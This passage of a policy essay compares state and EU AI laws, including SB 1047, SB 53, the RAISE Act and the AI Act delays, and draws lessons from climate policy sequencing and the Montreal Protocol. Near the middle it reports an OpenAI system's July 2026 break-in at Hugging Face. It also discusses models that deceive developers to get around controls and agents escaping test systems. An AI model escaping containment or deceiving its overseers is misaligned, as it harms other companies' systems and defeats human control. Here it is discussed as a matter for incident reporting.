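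An agreement also doesn't bind the people who have to carry it out. Colorado's legislators mostly respected the task force's deal but were free to rewrite it. Federal agencies have the same freedom. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that handled student loans said an Education Department official had promised to follow any consensus reached in negotiations over new rules. A federal appeals court held that they could not enforce such a promise, and worried that it would give the industry the power to regulate itself.

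That freedom is valuable, because a private deal between organised groups may leave out people no group represents. It also means negotiators should settle as much as they can in the text of the law. Colorado's task force reached agreement on liability, but the law left it largely to the attorney general to define what "materially influence" covers, and how many applicants get any rights depends on that phrase. Publishing draft rules alongside the bill would have let both sides see what they were agreeing to.

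## Vetoed state AI bills and their successors

Colorado's legislators passed their AI law first and negotiated over it afterwards. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. The two texts suggest that SB 53 became law more because its duties were lighter than because of the consultation that preceded it.

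### What SB 1047 required

Colorado's law dealt with unfair decisions, but Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million.

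Before training such a model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required annual independent audits of each developer from 2026. It also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and required operators of large computing clusters to find out who was using them to train models.

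The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, theft, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages.

SB 1047 was less rushed than Colorado's bill. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the Senate first passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. According to Bustamante, Wiener amended it on 15 August on industry advice, dropping a proposed state regulator and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9.

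The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Senator Wiener argued that governments had often waited for technology to do harm before acting. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups led the business opposition. After the veto, the chamber's president said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and threatened the state's position as a global hub (CalChamber).

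### Newsom's reasons

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered models based on their size and cost, which Newsom said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of how the system was used. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI's abilities and risks were developing.

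In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and accepted that California might have to regulate AI alone if Congress did nothing. He announced the same day that experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails.

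Taken literally, the first objection was an argument for a broader law than SB 1047, one that also covered dangerous models from small companies. This makes it useful for judging what happened next.

### The expert report

Newsom's three experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, came out on 17 June.

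It takes no side on any bill. Under its motto, "trust but verify", companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures. It therefore favours third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The report gives more specific advice on thresholds. Lawmakers can choose which developers to cover by company size, by the cost of training, by how a model performs in risk tests, or by how widely people use it. Bommasani and colleagues warn against using company size, because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They also advise against relying on training computation alone. It is easy to estimate in advance, but it predicts risk poorly, partly because newer models do more of their computing while answering a question. Risk tests measure danger more directly, but developers can run them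 only once the model exists, which is too late for duties that should apply during training.

The group also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field.

Newsom released the report while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. His office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the report as California's answer. The US Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill two weeks later.

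### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener amended it to include the report's ideas on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes that July draft and the committee's additions. The committee's second analysis, the September *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts that followed. The last column uses the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

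| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Must describe the developer's own approach | Must describe the developer's own approach, and the developer must follow it |
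| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed, with published reasons | Release allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Must be possible | Must disclose whether it is possible | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
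| Models used inside the company | Must assess before any use beyond training and testing | Must publish risk assessments | Must send the state confidential summaries |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Computing clusters | Must check customers | No duty | No duty |
| Updating the thresholds | By regulation | By regulation | Officials recommend; legislators decide |
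| Maximum fine | 10% of training computation costs, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's computation threshold and its basic idea of a published safety plan. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to be able to shut a model down, the audits, and the checks on customers buying computing power. It added a public report for each new model and a yearly public summary of incidents.

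The most useful new feature of SB 53 may be that a large developer must keep its own published promises or face a fine. But the developer writes those promises and can change them at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a developer that rewrote its protocol would still have had to take reasonable care.

Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have much lighter duties. Their reports on new models need only give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and the languages the model supports. They must also report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

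### Did the expert report make the difference?

SB 53 met only some of Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047, which suggests that those objections were not decisive. He had criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on the biggest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold for computing operations and adds a revenue test that leaves out more companies. Like SB 1047, it doesn't distinguish between a system used in a hospital and one used in a video game. Newsom had also wanted a law that could keep pace with AI, but SB 53 is arguably less adaptable than SB 1047 because only the legislature can change its thresholds. SB 53 clearly meets his objection to strict standards, because it sets very few.

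SB 53 also departs from the experts' advice. They warned against thresholds based on company size and wanted outsiders to evaluate models, but the law has a size threshold and requires no audits. In a joint letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, CalChamber, TechNet and another trade association quoted the warning about small developers from the experts' report and asked for a law that focused on "model risk, not developer size". They also objected to the fines and asked for 60 days to fix breaches.

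The changes to SB 53 in the summer of 2025 suggest that the experts supplied the bill's structure, while its opponents had more influence over how demanding it was. In July the committee used the experts' report to make the bill stricter, adding the audits and the disclosure about shutdown. By September legislators had removed both, raised the revenue threshold fivefold and cut the top fine by 90%. The committee says they made these changes "to address opposition concerns".

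Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, although votes in the legislature changed very little. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Newsom had asked for evidence and received a report from well-known experts, so he could sign a bill on the subject without appearing to back down. That probably helped, but nobody can say whether he would have signed the July draft.

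The legislature held its final vote on SB 53 about ten weeks after the bill's main provisions first appeared, whereas SB 1047 took nearly seven months from introduction to final vote. The last major cuts to SB 53 came in the 5 September version, eight days before the final vote, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. More careful drafting therefore cannot explain why SB 53 succeeded, although the experts had spent nine months on the ideas behind it.

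Some company positions did shift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also pointed out that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, so the law would require little new work from them and would stop competitors from cutting back. Under Patashnik's theory, this is a strength, because companies that already comply have a reason to defend the law. It also limits the law's effect, because a rule that mostly matches current practice changes little until a company tries to do less.

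The effect of the proposed federal moratorium is harder to judge. The lack of a federal law cannot explain why Newsom changed course, because he had raised it in his veto message a year before his signing statement stressed California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The moratorium proposal was new, and because Newsom was campaigning against it, it may have made signing a state law more attractive to him. It may also have encouraged caution, since SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it and allows state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* suggests that pressure from both industry and Washington has held back broad state AI laws, leaving more room for narrow ones about transparency.

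SB 53's much lighter duties best explain why it was signed after SB 1047 was vetoed. The expert report also helped, but less. Stronger evidence of risk might also explain the signature, but that evidence would be a reason for a stricter law than SB 1047.

### Virginia, New York and Connecticut

Virginia's HB 2094 was closer to Colorado's first law than to SB 1047. It would have required developers to disclose the risks of AI used in decisions about jobs, healthcare, education and similar matters, and organisations using it to plan for those risks (IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*). The bill passed narrowly in February 2025 (Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*) and would have applied from July 2026 (Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*).

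Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's AI bill on 24 March. Davis Polk (2025) quotes his complaint that its "rigid framework" would most burden small firms without large legal departments. Mondaq's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* says compliance would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for the veto, saying nobody had properly analysed the bill's effect on smaller businesses. Consumer groups also disliked the bill. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called it "full of loopholes and exemptions", so few organised groups had much reason to fight for it.

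Youngkin also argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. On that view, a successor bill was unnecessary, and none became law before he left office in January 2026.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes to a bill without vetoing it. The RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, passed both houses in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to pass amendments in their next session. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53 and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days.

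The method avoided the year-long delay between California's two bills, but it did little to protect the New York bill's penalties. Hochul could still have vetoed the act, so legislators who refused the changes risked getting no law.

Connecticut started 2024 with the same model bill as Colorado. Its Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed them and the House never voted on them. Connecticut finally passed a law in 2026. Colorado passed its first law in 2024, argued over it for two years, and replaced it in 2026 before it had bound any company.

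### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for its fines, and the public cannot use the state's records law to obtain incident reports or companies' summaries of internal risks. The first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, with names and company details removed, are due in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can examine companies' published plans and model reports but cannot tell how many incidents have been reported to the state. The Department of Technology must also make its first recommendations on the thresholds by January 2027.

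The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the final cuts to SB 53 may matter. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report any loss of control that caused death, injury, or damage to property or money. The signed law dropped damage to property or money, so an escaped system that only damages another company's computers doesn't count as a reportable loss of control.

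The break-in could still count under a different category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe and must not come from a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue either way. SB 1047 would have made reporting much harder to avoid, because it covered any critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

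A disclosure law is supposed to ensure that the state learns of near misses before a disaster. If it is unclear whether SB 53 requires this one to be reported, the law's definition of an incident needs changing more urgently than the size of its fines. Legislators could change the definition without restoring any of SB 1047's technical requirements.

### What a veto costs

New California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of its duties would have started in January 2025, a year before SB 53's. The veto therefore delayed disclosure duties by about a year, which did fairly little harm because the main developers already published safety plans voluntarily. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the veto delayed those indefinitely.

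However, the veto spared companies from preparing for duties that might soon have changed. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, but in 2025 the Assembly committee wanted to wait until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was still young. California might well have had to postpone the audit requirement, as Colorado postponed its whole law.

A veto also changes the bargaining over the next bill. After California's veto, supporters had a strong reason to accept cuts because failing to agree meant having no frontier AI law, whereas Colorado's task force could fall back on the 2024 law. That may be part of why SB 53 lost its audits, while Colorado's replacement law kept human review and explanations for rejected applicants. The comparison is only suggestive because the two laws regulate very different companies.

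Colorado's replacement law, however, applies from January 2027, a year later than SB 53, even though Colorado passed its first law four months before Newsom's veto. Enacting a law that officials already plan to rewrite can leave people unprotected for longer than a veto followed by a prompt second attempt.

A second attempt after a veto is uncertain. Newsom publicly accepted the need for a law, commissioned advice and had a willing legislature, whereas Youngkin thought existing law was enough. A governor who vetoes a bill but wants a better one could reduce the uncertainty by listing the duties that would be acceptable and setting a date for a new bill. Newsom did neither in his veto message, so legislators had to find out over the following year how much they would have to give up.

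## Starting small and raising requirements in steps

SB 53 became law by requiring much less of AI developers than the bill Newsom had vetoed. People who accept a light first law often expect to tighten it later. Climate researchers call this approach policy sequencing. A government starts with measures that it can pass now and that are chosen to make stricter ones possible later.

### How an early measure can help a later one

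Many economists think the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gases is a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in permits to emit. California and the EU instead promoted clean technology first, as Meckling, Sterner and Wagner wrote in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017). This lowered the technology's cost and built up businesses that would gain from further emissions cuts.

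*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four barriers to a strict rule: it may cost too much, the firms that would lose from it may be better organised than those that would gain, the government may lack the staff and knowledge to run it, and business may move to places that have not acted. An early measure helps if it lowers one barrier without raising another.

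Germany is one of their two main examples. In 2000, solar power there needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Germany guaranteed producers a fixed price, which gave manufacturers a protected market to learn in, and costs fell to a small fraction of that level. The money also went to new companies outside the big utilities, and they became a strong political force behind the policy. The environment ministry, which had started out in nuclear safety, learned energy policy by running an earlier version of the scheme. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and later added a goal of at least 80% by 2050.

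The scheme's success nearly ended it. The surcharge that paid for it rose by 47% between 2012 and 2013, which caused a public outcry, and the government switched to auctions to control costs. By 2016 the government had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power, from at least part of the surcharge.

Pahle and colleagues say that to prove sequencing worked, a researcher must identify a barrier, explain how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard.

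Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied the order in which the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters adopted climate policies. They sorted the policies into eight types and recorded when each country first used each type in each part of its economy. Carbon pricing tended to come last, and countries took between 5 and 18 years on average to move to it from other policies. Countries with a wider range of earlier policies also tended to set higher carbon prices.

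This fits the theory, but Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a government already planning a carbon price may adopt the other policies to prepare for it. Their data also omit Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which priced carbon early, because the records of those countries' other policies were incomplete. The sequences come only from countries that went on to adopt a carbon price. At the end of 2020, about 150 countries still had none, and 85% of the world's emissions were not covered by one.

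Early steps may make a strict rule easier to pass, but they don't seem to remove the need for one. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a US policy that began with subsidies. To reach the same long-term emissions cuts, it still needed penalties about as large as those in a policy that began with penalties.

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress cut back in 2025, is the main counterexample. Of the 20 congressional districts due to gain the most investment from one of its tax credits, 17 had Republican members, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 voted for the bill that cut the law back. The law had less than three years to work, which is too short a time to support the claim in Nordhaus's *After the Green Vortex* that the vote was "the nail in the coffin" for the idea that green spending builds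 lasting coalitions. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) suggests one reason the investment didn't protect the law. In 2024 surveys of more than 5,000 people, those living near a clean energy project were more likely to notice it but no more likely to credit President Biden. Beneficiaries can hardly defend a policy if they don't connect it with what they gained. An AI auditing firm would make that connection, because it would know which law created its business.

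### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* is the best-known rule that began modestly and became strict. Governments signed it in September 1987 because chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The protocol froze each richer country's use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then required a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

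The treaty's members agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000. They brought that deadline forward to 1996 when they met in Copenhagen in November 1992. The yearly limits for a richer country that used 100 tonnes in 1986 changed as follows.

| Year | 1987 treaty | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
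| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 to 2004, each year | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ten-year total** | **605** | **145** | **25** |

(The 1998 figure averages the limits before and after July. The table leaves out exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.)

Both meetings took place before the first 20% cut was due, so members were responding to better science and better substitutes rather than to experience with the cuts. The treaty requires members to reassess its limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of alternatives. The London decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cites these assessments as its basis.

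Each government must usually ratify changes to a treaty, which takes years and lets reluctant countries stay out. Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol still requires ratification, but members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through a faster procedure called adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. The limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. At first, the majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption. An amendment agreed in London and published by UNEP replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest.

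Some adjustments are tiny. In 1995, members tightened the cap on a group of temporary CFC substitutes by replacing "Three point one" with "Two point eight" (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

Under the 1987 treaty, the 50% cut would also apply automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Stopping the cut required a larger coalition than tightening it, and countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could keep it in place.

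A schedule of future cuts gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes, but new evidence also pushed them away from CFCs. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning well beyond Antarctica, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Nobody can say how much the first step or the new evidence would have achieved alone.

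### Does AI have the same advantages?

A few companies train the most capable AI models, just as a few made most of the world's CFCs. This makes both industries fairly easy to monitor, although smaller AI developers sometimes catch up quickly.

The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem for the comparison. A refrigerator owner doesn't care which gas keeps the food cold, and DuPont could sell the replacement gas. Someone who buys an AI model to find security flaws wants the same ability that makes it dangerous, and a developer that removes the ability has nothing to sell in its place. The comparison works better for precautions. A model can do the same work inside a well-contained system as in a leaky one, so legislators could tighten containment rules in steps as the methods improve. Limits on capability would meet much more resistance than containment rules.

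Officials could also count CFCs in tonnes, whereas the results of AI capability tests are much easier to dispute. And the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which discouraged free riding. No US state can restrict trade with another country in that way. But lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so avoiding all three would be costly for a developer.

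### When the first step is also the last

A weak first law can also make a stronger one less likely. Voters and legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, and companies that do well under the law may resist changes to it. Pahle and colleagues call the second danger a "bad lock-in". They cite anecdotal evidence that German renewable energy companies opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced their subsidies. They also note that governments find it hard to remove exemptions for older plants from pollution rules.

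The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 created a legal form of lock-in by preempting most state rules on commercial email. It lets companies send unsolicited advertising until the recipient objects. Congress also ordered the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national do-not-email registry, but in 2004 the commission advised against creating one, partly because spammers could have used it as a list of working addresses. Congress has never created the registry, so a federal rule that might have been a first step still prevents most states from going further. A federal AI law that copied SB 53's disclosure duties and preempted stricter state laws could also keep states from going further.

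How much this objection matters depends on how much the first law achieves. In an invented example, a strong law is worth 100 points a year and a weak one 30, and legislators care about the next ten years. If they hold out for the strong law, it has a 60% chance of passing after four years, so its expected value is 0.6 × 6 × 100 = 360 points. If they pass the weak law now, they get 30 points a year for ten years, plus 70 more in each of the last six years if they strengthen it. If the chance of strengthening it is *q*, the expected total is 300 + 420*q*. Starting small is therefore better unless the weak law cuts the chance of a strong one from 60% to below about 14%.

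Now suppose the weak law is worth only 10 points a year. The total becomes 100 + 540*q*, and starting small is worse if the chance of strengthening the law falls below 48%, which even mild complacency could cause. Legislators should worry most about lock-in when a first law only restates what companies already do.

### What disclosure laws could lead to

Published safety plans let legislators compare developers' practices. If most developers already test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, a law can require the rest to do so, and nobody can plausibly call the requirement unworkable. Cost also becomes less of an obstacle. The comparison is possible only if companies describe their practices in enough detail, and it is difficult when the law lets each company choose its own format.

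Nobody knows which precautions would prevent the most harm, but incident reports help identify them. For example, several reports of AI agents escaping from test systems would support a specific containment requirement. Reporting also gives officials practice understanding these systems before they have to enforce harder requirements. The Montreal Protocol depended on reporting too, because its limits were percentages of the amounts countries declared for 1986.

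Audits would let the state attach consequences to what companies say about themselves. Insurers, courts and regulators could rely on an auditor's finding in ways they can't rely on a company's own description. But if an audit only checks a company against its own plan, a company with vague promises can pass easily, so the next step would be a common minimum standard.

### California's second step

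On 9 September 2026, less than a year after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 813, a law on AI auditing. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire one or to undergo an audit. A company that chooses to be audited can use the audit as evidence if it is sued, but a court need not treat it as conclusive.

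SB 813 therefore adds nothing to developers' duties, but it lowers a barrier to audit requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists four bills, including SB 53, that once contained such requirements, and none of those requirements became law. It also quotes business groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' own conduct. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from that date bars unregistered people from carrying out audits needed for compliance with state law.

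Legislators scaled back SB 813 before passing it. The June version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards and review them at least once a year. The enacted law has no commission and no such standards, and provides only for "regular" review of the auditors' criteria. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

California did require audits of one kind of AI product that September. SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

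Illinois's frontier AI law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, closely follows the California and New York laws but adds a stricter requirement. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own published frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so vague promises in those frameworks could still be a problem.

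Pahle and colleagues call this kind of spread "ratcheting out", and it counts against the strongest version of the lock-in objection. California's light law, SB 53, did not stop Illinois from passing a stronger one nine months later, and probably made that easier by supplying a text that developers had already accepted. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and Anthropic's reasons had more to do with AI than with earlier laws. In 2024 it wanted to develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for "more serious and binding regulation" because the risks were "clearly here". A harder test will come when a state proposes a law that the largest developers oppose.

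The dates also weaken the business groups' argument about the shortage of auditors. Under AB 1405, California will have registered auditors a year before the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have begun. The shortage was a good reason to start the audits late but not to remove the requirement, and supporters now have to win the vote again.

### Writing the next step into the first law

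A legislature can include a way to tighten the law later, so that it doesn't have to start from nothing. The methods differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Method | Who decides | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials report, then legislators vote | The old rule stays | Yearly advice on SB 53's thresholds |
| Adjustable threshold | Officials or treaty members change a number | The old number stays | The Montreal Protocol's adjustments |
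| Capability trigger | Testers measure a model, and the result starts a duty | The duty never starts if nobody tests | Stricter containment for models that pass a hacking test |
| Scheduled step | The first law sets the date | The stricter rule applies | The 50% cut of 1987; Illinois's audits from 2028 |

A review clause is the easiest to pass because it commits nobody to anything. It is more effective when it sets a date and specifies the question the review must answer. California's climate law, for example, requires the state's air regulator to update a plan covering all sectors every five years. SB 813's instruction to review the criteria "regularly" sets no date.

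Letting officials adjust a threshold is faster than amending the law, and suits numbers that go out of date, such as SB 53's threshold for training computation. But officials who can tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too, and a new governor may appoint people who want to. A law can reduce that risk by allowing officials to move the threshold only within a range, or by requiring them to publish an expert assessment first.

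Capability triggers base requirements directly on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and Amodei proposes that outside testers examine every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Combining the two measures makes sense because regulators can use the amount of computation, which developers can estimate in advance, to determine who must test, and then use the results to determine which further duties apply.

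The tests have to be hard to manipulate. A developer that wants to avoid a duty may test its model half-heartedly, so someone else should run or repeat the tests. Models can also gain abilities suddenly, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2026. If legislators wait until a trigger is met to decide which duty it starts, that duty will come too late.

A scheduled step takes effect unless opponents act to stop it, so it suits duties that protect scattered people from organised companies. It is also the method most likely to end in delay if the tools it needs are late. State legislatures can't copy the two-thirds rule that protected the 1987 cut, because an ordinary majority can generally repeal what an earlier majority passed. Opponents would still have to win that majority in a public vote. California could now schedule frontier AI audits to begin in 2030 unless the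 legislature votes otherwise, with criteria due in 2028 and registered auditors in 2029.

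## The EU AI Act and setting dates that can be kept

When a legal duty starts on a fixed date, the tools for meeting it need to be ready by then. The EU's AI Act scheduled its high-risk rules for 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The rules relied on technical standards that other organisations had not yet written. As August 2026 approached, none of those standards existed, and lawmakers moved the dates six days before the first rules were due to apply.

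### Why the rules needed standards

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much bias is too much. Harmonised standards turn the requirements into tests and procedures. If a company follows the standards, a regulator who thinks it is breaking the law has to show why.

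For some products, standards also determine whether the manufacturer needs an outside inspector. EU product laws often let manufacturers check their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards that cover all the Act's technical requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission can write as substitutes. Otherwise the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent inspector approved by a government. Governments were also late in setting up the system for approving these inspectors, so a manufacturer that had no standards to apply could have found very few inspectors available.

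### Missed dates

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first standard came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that month that the others were still in development.

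That first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. It doesn't cover the technical requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, so a lift manufacturer that follows it still cannot use the option of checking its own product.

The original schedule was optimistic. The Commission requested the standards seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so the drafters were working from rules that were still changing. CEN and CENELEC also work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow. The plan gave them about 23 months to write the standards and left companies another 16 to apply them, but the first standard alone took 41 months.

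Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act, and many did not. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Without the delay, some companies would have had to follow the rules with no standard, no guidelines and no national authority to ask.

The EU did keep one important date in the Act, as the rules for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025 as planned. Their main tool was a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. It appeared on 10 July, more than two months late but three weeks before companies needed it. That month, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed delaying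 the high-risk rules.

Both sets of rules belonged to the same law and faced many of the same opponents, so the comparison suggests that missing tools contributed a lot to the delay. The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose rules bind far fewer companies, and the Act spared those companies fines for the first year.

### From proposal to law

The Commission sent its proposal to Parliament and the Council of the EU on 19 November 2025, alongside a separate proposal on cookies and data. Parliament adopted its opening position in March 2026, and by 13 May the Council had promised in writing to accept the text negotiators had agreed on. Parliament approved that text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's procedure record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

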